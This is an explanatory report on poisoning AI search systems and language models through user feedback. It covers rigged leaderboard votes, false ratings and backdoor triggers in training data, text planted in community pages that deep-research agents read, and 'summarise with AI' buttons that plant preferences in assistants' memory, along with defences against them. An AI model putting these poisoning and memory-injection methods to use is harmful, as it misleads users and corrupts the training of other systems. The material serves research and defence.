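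The researchers adapted Nauru's approach to the leaderboard. The largest rise a model could get by adding copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average of each model's best rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The change prevents extreme cases but not small gains. Limiting how many similar models a company can enter would be a simpler precaution.

Favourable prompts are harder to deal with, because a real person can ask a genuine question in Hungarian and vote honestly. The proposed remedy is to group similar prompts and give each group equal weight, so that extra questions in one language do not increase its influence. Someone still has to choose the groups. Equal weighting also creates a new weakness, because if 20 votes in Croatian counted as much as 50,000 in English, a few false Croatian votes could have a large effect.

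### When votes guide model choice or training

If a company uses a manipulated leaderboard to choose the model for its AI search service, all of its users get a weaker model. If a company uses open voting to compare two versions of its own system, manipulated votes could also determine which version it chooses.

Votes can also become training data, as they did for one of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A false vote affects models' scores on a leaderboard. If it is also used for training, it labels one answer as better than another, and the reward model may learn to favour that answer's length, tone or claims. The effect could then extend to questions the attacker never asked.

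Prompts that favour one model can still distort results after voting ends. Fleisig and colleagues point out that developers sometimes reuse prompts from a leaderboard to test new models. If supporters of one model supplied many of those prompts, the later tests will also favour models like it. Deleting false votes would not correct this, because every vote may have been honest.

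## Poisoning a model through its feedback buttons

A false click or vote affects how often people see existing content. When a company trains a language model on its users' ratings, false ratings can also change what the model writes. This is a form of **feedback poisoning**, which means giving false or strategic feedback to change what a system later shows others.

An attacker who can insert examples into the training data controls the question, the answers and which answer is marked as better. An attacker with only an ordinary user's access controls just the question and the rating, because the model writes the answer.

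### Attacks on the training data

In early research, the attacker had access to the dataset. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) considered an attack by a dishonest annotator, one of the people a company pays to compare answers. The researchers reversed 5% of the judgements in a dataset to favour longer answers. The resulting model wrote the longer answer in 73.1% of comparisons with a model trained on the original data. Many companies charge by length, so an attack like this could cost users money.

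In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new pairs of answers instead of changing existing judgements. Their attacker wanted a model to praise or criticise a particular company, product or group, such as Coca-Cola. After they added false pairs amounting to 1% to 5% of the dataset, the reward model favoured the attacker's text 80% to 95% of the time.

### What an ordinary user can do

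*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tests whether someone with only a prompt box and rating buttons can teach a model something false. The user cannot write the model's answers, but can write prompts that lead it to give a false statement in some replies and an acceptable one in others. The user then gives the false replies a thumbs-up and the rest a thumbs-down.

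In preference tuning, ratings have the most effect when the model gives both the false reply and another reply fairly often, because each rating can then make the false one more likely at the expense of the other. If the model never produces the false statement, the user has nothing to reward. If it always does, a thumbs-up changes little because the probability of that reply is already close to 100%.

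Models were easy to steer this way. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of replies, and two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, gave it in 47% and 68%. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check and did not train it on the ratings.

An attacker's feedback can affect the replies other users get, even though they are unlikely to type the attacker's artificial prompts. The training data contains only the prompt, the reply and the rating, so training treats a thumbs-up as ordinary approval even if the user steered the model towards the reply. Training changes the parameters that the model uses to answer everyone. If many approved replies make the same claim about a subject, the model can learn to connect the claim with the subject and not just with the strange wording of the prompts. In the experiments, the effect was stronger when the attacker's prompts also included the question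 that an ordinary user would ask.

Preference tuning can teach a model false facts, although many researchers had assumed that it changes only a model's tone and style. Hillel and colleagues first tested this with full access to the training data. The trained model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. An ordinary user has much less control over the data.

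### Results with an ordinary user's access

Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and KTO, the tuning method for single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A typical training set had 2,000 examples, with 10% from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users. A script assembled the prompts, replies and ratings, so the attack never went through a working chatbot's interface.

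The table shows how often the model chose or wrote what the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's aim | Type of question | Attacker's examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 51–65% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 34% | 81% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 100, plus 10,000 honest | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | – | 53% |
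| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | – | 60% |
| Invented facts or false news | Open-ended | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | – | Almost no effect |
| Invented facts | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |

The invented animal was a "wag", said to live in the African jungle. Each multiple-choice question offered one statement that treated the wag as real and one that did not. Before the attack, the model chose the statement that treated it as real 5% of the time. The attack raised this to 51%, or 65% when the rated prompts included the ordinary question "What is a wag?"

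The false news included a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Before the poisoning, the model chose the false headlines 34% of the time, probably because it often guesses when it is unsure about financial questions. One hundred false examples raised this to 73%, even when mixed with 10,000 honest ones. If rating one answer takes a minute, one person could supply all 100 in under two hours.

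In the coding experiment, the attacker wanted programs that skip a standard security check when they connect to a website. Such a program would still work, so its user might not notice the missing check, but an attacker could intercept the data it sent.

The attack did little damage to the model's other abilities. On a short test covering many academic subjects, the model scored about 63% before training and about 60% after learning about the wag. A company that relied on general tests like this would probably not notice anything wrong.

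### Choosing a falsehood and writing one

The open-ended results are much less alarming. The researchers tested invented facts and false news with training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them false. When they then asked a plain question, such as what a wag is, the model gave the same kind of answer as before training. False claims appeared in 16% of answers only when half of a set of 10,000 examples came from the attacker, and the researchers describe that experiment as preliminary.

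Part of the difference is that a multiple-choice question supplies the false statement. The model only has to prefer it, whereas in an open-ended answer it has to come up with the statement itself. An increase from 5% to 65% multiplies the odds of choosing the falsehood by about 35. Suppose that the model originally had a one in 10,000 chance of writing the same falsehood in an open-ended answer. Multiplying those odds by 35 would raise the chance to only about one in 290. (The starting figure is invented, and training need not affect both kinds of question equally.)

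This may also explain why the coding attack worked in open-ended tasks. The model could already write code with or without the security check, so it did not have to learn anything new. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already does is easier than replacing its existing knowledge with a new claim. In AI search, it would then be easier to shift a recommendation between two familiar products than to make the model treat an imaginary product as real.

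The effect was also smaller with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The researchers trained a model with DPO on 2,000 pairs, 10% of them false. They report an effect of 11% for multiple-choice questions, measured relative to the untrained model, and 5% for open-ended answers. They call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. Still, the result shows that the attack works with more than one training method.

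*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) gives another reason to distinguish which answers a model prefers from which it writes. In the paper's experiment, 10% of the DPO pairs favoured an answer with a negative view of AI over a similar answer without it. The trained models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all of these pairs, but the answers they wrote to new prompts only partly reflected that preference. This may be because a model can satisfy the DPO objective without making the preferred answer likely overall.

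Hillel and colleagues did not test any commercial system, but they contacted major providers about the vulnerability. A company may discard suspicious ratings or not train on ratings at all, although OpenAI did use ratings for its GPT-4o update. It is also unclear how model size would affect the attack, because a larger model may have learned more true facts that contradict the false one but may also need fewer examples to learn the false one.

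### Whether the number or the share matters

In most of the MIT experiments, 10% of the ratings were false. If a company trained on a million ratings, an attacker would need about 100,000 false ones to reach the same share. At one minute per rating, that would take one person about 200 eight-hour days. If a few hundred false ratings are enough regardless of how many honest ones there are, almost anyone could carry out the attack.

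Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of false examples. They attribute this to the false examples all pushing the model towards the same claim, while honest ratings mostly concern other things. A thumbs-up on a pasta recipe contains no information about wags, so 10,000 such ratings do little to cancel out 100 false ones.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern at a much larger scale. They planted documents in the text that language models first learn from. Each document contained a **trigger**, a phrase that activates the planted behaviour, followed by nonsense. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produced nonsense after the phrase. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016%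 of the largest model's training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model on examples of harmful requests. But the attackers in these experiments had two advantages over a user who only rates answers. They wrote the training text themselves, and they used a trigger that ordinary text would rarely contain.

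Without a trigger phrase, an attacker may need a great deal of false data. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, reversed judgements in a dataset of about 42,500 comparisons between more and less harmful answers, then trained models on it with DPO. When they added a trigger, reversing about 212 judgements (0.5% of the data) could make a model give harmful answers after the phrase, but they had to pick the most influential comparisons using a model already trained on the clean data. Without a trigger, they had to reverse a carefully chosen 25% of the data to match the effect of reversing a random 50%.

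These results make sense if an attack's success depends on how much honest data opposes it. Few honest comparisons contain a secret phrase, so little in the dataset contradicts what the attacker teaches the model about it. But to make a model harmful in general, an attacker has to overcome all the honest judgements that favour harmless answers, which make up the dataset.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a version of this for an attacker who reverses existing judgements in a dataset used for DPO:

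number of reversed judgements ≥ G ÷ 2β

Here G measures how strongly the honest data pulls the model away from the one the attacker wants, and β is the same setting as in the DPO formula. Reversing one judgement can push the model by at most 2β. If the honest data pulls ten times as hard as that, the attacker needs at least 10 reversed judgements when they all push in exactly the right direction. If they push in unrelated directions, their combined push grows only with the square root of their number, so the attacker needs at least 100.

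In this theory, honest ratings unrelated to the attacker's claim add nothing to G, so collecting more of them doesn't change how many false ratings the attacker needs. Doubling the honest ratings that contradict the claim roughly doubles G, so the attacker needs more false ratings as the number of contradicting ratings grows.

The theory assumes a model much simpler than a real language model. In a real language model, subjects overlap and a rating on one can affect another. The tests on real preference data used at most 401 comparisons, and the researchers set up each test so that a successful attack existed. Their attacker is limited to comparisons already in the dataset. A user who writes their own prompts can make all their ratings push in the same direction, so the higher figure of 100 may give little protection against them.

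An earlier theory seems to support the view that the share matters. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker who adds new pairs can succeed with a number proportional to the size of the honest dataset. This is an upper limit on the smallest successful attack, so an attack with far fewer pairs might work, although Yang and colleagues describe it as the number an attacker needs. Nika and colleagues also prove a lower limit for DPO, but it isn't useful when the honest dataset is large. As in the later theory, the number of pairs needed depends on how closely the honest data already matches what the attacker wants. If it matches completely, the attacker does not have to add anything.

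In AI search, unusual subjects are easier targets. Thousands of people might rate answers about removing lawn weeds, and some of them will have tried the advice. Hardly anyone will rate answers about one company's new weed spray, so a few hundred ratings from its seller could be most of the feedback. But honest ratings protect the popular question only if they contradict the false claim. If most people like the claim because it sounds good, their ratings will help the attacker.

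Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model, which they had instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German words, and every prompt included the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose prompts contained other names or none, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

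Their explanation is that the name and the task of listing numbers always appeared together in the first dataset, so the model could not separate them. The ordinary lists showed the task without the name, which let the model link the German habit to Michael. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples as well as the trigger. It also trained the model to imitate text instead of learning from ratings, so it is uncertain whether the same thing happens with user feedback. Still, a company cannot assume that adding honest data will always weaken the effect of false data.

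**How the company uses the ratings.** The share of ratings that are false can matter again if the company trains on only some of them. Suppose it receives a million ratings, 100 of them false, and trains on a random sample of 10,000. On average, the sample will contain only one false rating. To get 100 into it, the attacker would have to submit about 10,000 false ratings, or 1% of the total, which would take one person about 167 hours. Sampling gives less protection if the company picks out ratings on rare subjects to make its training data more varied.

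The training method also affects how much data an attacker must falsify. Pathmanathan and colleagues compare their results with work in which an attacker had to falsify at least 4% of the data to plant a trigger when the company used a reward model and PPO. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues also found PPO harder to poison than DPO in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). They had to reverse 2% of the judgements in a small model's preference data to make the trigger work every time under DPO, while reversing 5% had no meaningful effect under PPO.

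But the attack on PPO succeeded when the researchers had also planted the trigger in an earlier stage of training, where models learn from example answers. Each attack looked harmless on its own. Ordinary users normally have no access to that stage, although they might if the company reuses highly rated conversations as example answers.

The attacks described so far try to make a model do or say something specific. The share of training data that is poisoned seems to matter more when an attacker only wants to make the model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the text used to train language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew approximately as a power of the corrupted share. A few hundred false ratings are therefore unlikely to ruin a whole search service,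 even if they can change its answer about one product.

### How far retrieval protects AI search

In AI search, the answer depends on the pages the system retrieves as well as on what the model has learned. No one has tested the MIT attack on such a system. A direct test would give the same poisoned model correct, relevant pages, pages that disagree, or no useful pages, and compare its answers. The existing evidence suggests that the answers would differ considerably across the three cases.

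Correct pages should help most with facts that are easy to look up. If someone asks how the S&P 500 is doing and the system retrieves today's figure, the model can copy it and is less likely to repeat an old falsehood. The false-news results therefore probably exaggerate the danger for an AI search system with a good source of current news. Similarly, a documentation page with a secure example might reduce the chance that the model writes insecure code.

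The protection is incomplete because models do not always follow their sources, as Agnoli and colleagues' audit of health overviews showed. If the retrieved passages leave a gap, a poisoned model could fill it with the attacker's claim. Gaps are most likely on unusual subjects, which have few good pages. Those subjects also attract few honest ratings, which makes the feedback on them easier to manipulate.

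The attack may work better when the retrieved pages disagree than when there are no pages. If one page presents the attacker's claim and another contradicts it, the model only has to choose between them rather than invent the claim. This resembles the multiple-choice questions, where the attack was strongest. The answer could then cite a real page that supports the false claim. Attackers can also plant the pages themselves, as *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) warns in its title.

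False feedback could also change what a model searches for, before it sees any pages. Suppose ratings have taught a model that a homemade spray kills weeds but not grass. When a user asks about a weedy lawn, the model might search for the recipe and never look for evidence that the spray is safe. It would then retrieve only pages about how to make the spray. This is speculation, but it is plausible because the same model can write both the sub-queries and the answer.

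However, AI search may give an attacker fewer chances to produce the false statements. The MIT attack needs a model that follows the user's instructions about what to write, and a conversational service such as AI Mode probably does this more than an AI Overview. Google also describes rewarding AI Mode for statements that the model's inputs support. A reward like this would count against a false claim that appears in none of the retrieved pages, however many thumbs-up it received.

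## Changing answers through public posts and assistant memory

False ratings don't affect a model until the company retrains it, but a public post can change answers much faster. If the seller of a weed spray praises it on a gardening forum, an AI search system can repeat the praise as soon as the search index includes the thread. People who read the answer may then mention the spray on other sites, and the system can retrieve those pages too.

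Some public posts that change AI answers are genuine feedback. Suppose someone follows an AI answer that recommends a spray, kills their lawn and describes the result on a gardening forum. Other gardeners vote the comment to the top, and the next AI answer warns about the spray. Users have corrected the system without pressing a thumbs-down button, and they did so after seeing how the advice turned out.

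The seller's post is ordinary spam, because it isn't a reaction to an answer and the seller might have written it even without AI search. Bought votes are closer to feedback poisoning, because they are false judgements that affect which comments people and search engines notice. Users' tastes may add to the problem, since voters on *Search Arena* slightly preferred answers that cited blogs and social media. A company that trained on such votes could make its system rely more on pages that anyone can add to.

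### Adding a recommendation to a community page

A deep-research agent is an AI search system that runs many searches for one question and writes a long report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech, tests whether a single altered page can still influence such a report. The researchers asked three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and Mexican restaurants in Austin. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and the same pages kept coming up. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

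For each topic, the researchers invented a product or business and chose the community page that each agent retrieved most often. Whenever an agent retrieved that page, their software added about 13 words of praise to the excerpt the agent received, so they posted nothing online.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the invented product | Reports naming it when the agent retrieved the page |
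|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

In one report, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent restaurant alongside real ones and cited Reddit as its source. The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads. With text added to three threads per topic, 18% to 31% of reports included the invented product, although the added text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved.

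Success depended on the subject. Once the agents had retrieved the altered page, 45% to 100% of their reports named a fake roadside assistance company, but at most 30% named a fake cryptocurrency. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

Some features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The researchers chose the pages using records of the agents' own searches, which an outsider would not have. In the main test, they put the praise directly into the excerpt, but a real search engine might never include a new comment in its excerpt. No moderator could delete anything, and all three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. However, the researchers made the attack harder by always adding their text at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

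Testing commercial agents would have required publishing false claims, so the study examined the agents' citations instead. Community sites received 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's agent. The risk from public posts may therefore vary greatly between products.

The researchers also tried to detect the added text with filters that look for unnatural wording. The praise was more fluent than genuine posts, so such a filter would have removed honest comments first. Blocking community sites altogether stopped the attack. The researchers say this makes reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue, plausibly but without measuring it, that the score does not fully capture what a report loses by leaving out people's first-hand experience.

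### A made-up concept in live search tools

For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai published false material, but only on harmless subjects. In April 2026, they posted 27 articles on nine sites, including YouTube and Medium. The articles covered an invented engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers. Each contained made-up names and figures that the researchers could recognise later. They then questioned ten AI search tools about all three topics every day for a week.

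All four English-language tools cited the invented concept within the week. The table covers each tool's answers about the concept from the day that tool first cited one of the articles.

| Tool | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 93.7% | 53.3% |
| Google AI | 45.5% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 37.1% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 10.0% |

A tool can cite an article without endorsing its claims. Perplexity cited the articles without repeating any of their details. An answer that mentioned a planted figure only to question it would count in both columns.

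For the other two topics, only Perplexity among the four tools cited a planted article about junior programmers, and none cited one about the keyboard. Competition from other pages probably explains this. Only the planted articles discussed the Cactus Gravity Protocol, whereas a tool can answer questions about keyboards or programmers' jobs from many other sources. But the researchers also asked different kinds of questions about different topics, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

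Liu and colleagues also tested ten more made-up subjects, including a snack shop, a toy and a theme park, with three planted posts for each. Nine of the ten appeared in answers from at least one of the ten tools, and 32.4% of all answers cited a planted post. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the tools misread its name. These figures combine the English-language and Chinese tools, so they don't show how often the four tools in the table would repeat such claims.

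In each of five matched comparisons, an article on a site that AI search tools often cited appeared in answers before one on a rarely cited site. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 articles to appear in answers at all, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week.

The researchers deleted all 27 false articles after 11 days, but some tools were still citing them when the test ended four days later. A forum moderator who removes a false post may therefore have to wait before AI search tools stop using it in their answers.

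In a BBC test reported by Newser, the journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that declared him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so the page had little competition.

This can work even when there are real competitors. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones. Tests like these show that such manipulation is possible, but not how often it succeeds, because people are more likely to publicise the attempts that work.

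### Why being named is worth more than a link

People click on a cited source in about 1% of searches with an AI Overview, so a publisher that depends on visits gains little from a citation. A company that sells a product can benefit without any visits if the answer names the product.

An AI answer can cite a company's page without naming the company. Some companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put themselves first. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that 83% of the AI answers citing such lists did not name the company. Even at that rate, if 10,000 people saw answers that cited a spray seller's list, about 1,700 would see the seller's name, while no more than about 100 would click the link.

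A gardening society that spends a season testing sprays is in a worse position than a company that sells them. An AI search system can use the society's findings without sending it readers, and the society has no spray to sell. If this continues, sellers will have more reason than testers to publish advice about sprays.

The best place to publish depends on the system a company wants to influence. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) analysed 396,188 citations collected between June and September 2026. In that sample, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the websites of the companies in question. For Gemini, 83% went to other sites, with Reddit alone receiving 13%. A seller who wants to influence Gemini's answers therefore has a strong reason to appear on Reddit.

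Firms already sell this service. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a company called RedRover that advertises brand placements on Reddit as a way to change AI search results. Liu and colleagues paid another firm $14 to promote an invented research technique. The firm published 13 posts on five Chinese sites within 28 minutes, and an hour after that the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, so it is weak evidence of what a company in a crowded market would get for its money.

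Fake posts also harm the communities that host them. According to 404 Media, the Reddit forum r/biohackers banned discussion of peptides because sellers' inauthentic posts had become overwhelming. The ban protects readers from the sellers, but it also stops people from sharing real experiences, including bad ones, that an AI search system could have used.

### Google's spam policy and its limits

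Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". A site that breaks the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google made the change on 15 May 2026 and called it a clarification rather than a new rule. Existing bans, such as the one on mass-produced pages that don't help users, therefore also apply to attempts to influence AI answers. On the same day, Google advised website owners to offer valuable, unique content and debunked common myths about optimising for AI.

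The penalties apply to websites, so they work poorly against a planted comment. The spray seller does not own the gardening forum, and demoting the whole forum would also make its honest advice harder to find. Google acknowledges that site owners are often unaware of spam that users add. Google also prohibits publishing on a respected site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking, but the rule exempts forums and comment sections.

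Google therefore needs the forums' help. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google expanded its guidance on preventing user-generated spam to cover tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps.

Intent is also hard to prove. A satisfied gardener and a paid promoter can write the same sentence about a spray, and an AI answer links to the post without showing who paid for it. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that suddenly change subject and for near-identical posts that appear on several sites at about the same time. Investigators can use these patterns to decide where to look, but the patterns don't prove intent, and a careful promoter can avoid them.

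*Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google said it has released so many spam updates in 2026 because there is much more new content than before. Google also said that it uses AI to catch more spam.

Google appears able to suppress the cruder tactics. The marketing specialist Lily Ray found that AI Overviews' citations of lists whose authors rank themselves first had fallen by 38%, although this does not prove that the May policy was responsible. A single favourable comment in a long thread is harder to recognise than such a list. Even if Google excludes a false post from its own results, other companies' systems may still retrieve it from Reddit.

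### Planting a preference in an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence their website visitors' AI assistants. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request that asks for the summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company in later conversations.

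The assistant treats the planted instruction as the user's own preference, so the button in effect forges explicit feedback. Someone who asked for a summary of an article about lawns could later get a biased recommendation for a weed spray.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests like this in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for adding such buttons to a website helps explain why the tactic has spread.

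These figures are for attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants saved the instruction. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot.

An instruction can also reach the memory through a document that the user asks an assistant to read. To prevent this, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) sets out a rule that the assistant should save something only if the user's own typed message asks it to. The rule makes sense for documents, but it may not stop the buttons, because they put the instruction where the user would normally type. To apply the rule there, the assistant would have to distinguish words the user typed from words that came from a link.

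A planted memory normally affects one account, and the company has to get each person to click. Once stored, it can affect answers whenever the user returns to the subject, whichever pages the system finds. A planted forum post can influence answers to people who have never visited the forum, but only when the system retrieves that page. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) examines a combination of the two, in which social media posts that an AI agent reads bias what it stores in its memory. One post could then leave a lasting preference in many accounts, and deleting the post would not remove that preference.

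Planted memories are also harder for outsiders to discover than false posts on a public forum, which moderators, competitors and researchers can all find. A saved memory is visible in the user's own settings, where Microsoft recommends checking for entries the user doesn't remember creating.

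## Safeguards for learning from user feedback

To defend against bad feedback, a company can limit who rates answers, discard suspicious ratings, combine the rest so that a small group cannot decide the result, train on something other than approval, and refuse to launch a version that fails an accuracy check. The first three defenses work mainly against people who cheat. They don't stop honest users from rewarding wrong answers they like, so the company has to address that problem by changing what it rewards in training and checking accuracy before launch.

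### Limits on who may rate

The simplest safeguard is a limit on how many ratings each account can give. Suppose 100 accepted ratings are enough to change a model's answers about a new weed spray, which is roughly the number needed for false financial news in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment. Without a limit, the spray's seller can supply them all from one account. If each account can give only five ratings on a topic, the seller needs 20 accounts. The limit has little effect on honest users, because few people rate more than five answers about the same spray.

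Limits on each account make an attack harder but don't prevent it, because an attacker can open more accounts. They work better when each account needs its own phone number and a month of ordinary use than when it takes a minute to open. Limits on prompts can matter more than limits on votes. In the simulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, moving a model from fifth place to first took about 206,000 prompts. If each account could send 100 prompts a day, an attacker would need about 69 accounts working for a month. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) recommends similar limits but warns that one leaderboard relies on logins from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site where accounts are still easy to create.

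Attackers can also buy old accounts that already look trustworthy. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes this trade and cites a mathematical result that no reputation rule that treats all accounts alike can be immune to Sybils, which are fake accounts run by one person. A rule that starts from accounts the company already trusts can be immune, but someone has to choose those accounts, and the trusted users may never ask about a new weed spray.

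Rare queries remain exposed to manipulation because they attract little honest feedback. If honest users have rated only ten answers about the spray, the seller's 100 ratings make up 91% of the total. The company could ignore feedback on a topic until 200 established accounts have rated it. This would shut out the seller's 20 accounts but also discard the ten honest ratings, including any from people whose lawns died.

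Removing suspected fake reviews can leave too little feedback to score an agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a public system for reviewing AI agents on blockchains. The researchers looked for reviewers whose accounts had received money from a common source, and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers on three blockchains as Sybils. Deleting the flagged reviews more often left an agent with no score than with a corrected one. Shared funding isn't proof of cheating, so some of the deleted reviews may have been honest.

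### Deciding which ratings to keep

A company can try to remove false ratings after collecting them. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), an early test from Meta, studied how a chatbot could learn when some of its users were trolls. Simulated users, half of them trolls, labelled messages as safe or unsafe. The researchers then trained a classifier on 200 of these labels, about ten from each user.

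Each method for finding false labels trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the labels in the rest. One method removed every label that disagreed with the prediction. Another also removed all the labels from any user whose labels disagreed too often. The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong on clean test messages.

| Method | Trolls who give the wrong label 80% of the time | Trolls who submit only subtly unsafe messages and call them safe |
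|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users and labels | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the false labels | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped against ordinary trolls because they kept giving false labels. The method also discarded some good data, since only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples. Ju and colleagues found a similar advantage on 527 messages from real conversations with BlenderBot 3, although the task there was to spot bad messages rather than false ratings.

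The last column, which covers users the researchers call "gaslight trolls", is more worrying because both filters made the classifier perform worse than it did with no protection. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind as the trolls', so nothing in it contradicted their labels. A seller who rates only answers about their own new product is in much the same position.

Other filters look for carelessness. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing people two answers from models of different ability. Suppose careful users prefer the stronger model 74% of the time, and careless ones click at random. Then

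share of choices for the stronger model = 0.5 + attentiveness × (0.74 − 0.5)

A user who chooses the stronger model's answer 62% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5, and one who chooses it half the time has an attentiveness of zero. In experiments with 400 simulated users, dropping the least attentive fifth of users before training raised the new model's win rate against the original by one to six percentage points. The filter did not help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then looked alike.

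This method was not designed to catch an attacker. A seller who makes 45 careful choices and five dishonest ones about weed sprays would look like an attentive user. The experiments also used a reward model to simulate attentive users, so they show that filtering brings a model closer to that reward model's preferences, which may or may not include factual accuracy.

Filtering feedback can change the outcome even when nobody is cheating. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data, and the majority view on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. They see this as evidence that much of the original data was noise. But a company that discards everyone who disagrees with the majority may also discard the few gardeners who know that the spray kills grass. Filtering conversations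 by their content can also fail. Williams and colleagues found that their models learned harmful behaviour that the filter did not recognise.

### Combining ratings so that cheating doesn't pay

A company can also reduce the influence of false ratings that get past its filters by using the median rating instead of the average. If four people rate an answer 3 out of 10 and a seller with a stake in it rates it 10, the average rises to 4.4 but the median stays at 3. The fake-tolerant ranking methods described earlier similarly limit the effect of false clicks.

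The median protects the result only while honest raters are in the majority. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this in a different setting, where several participants train a shared model. A defence based on the median failed once 60% of the participants were fake. Another defence, which ignored participants whose contributions were too similar, worked perfectly against identical fakes but failed when the attacker added random variation to them. On a rare query, 20 accounts can easily be the majority, so robust averaging depends on the limits applied before it.

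**Self-interested raters.** Real people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about clarity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for clarity. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1.0 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike clarity, A's total falls to 0.5 and B, the answer that rater prefers, wins. This example is adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which proves that a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad.

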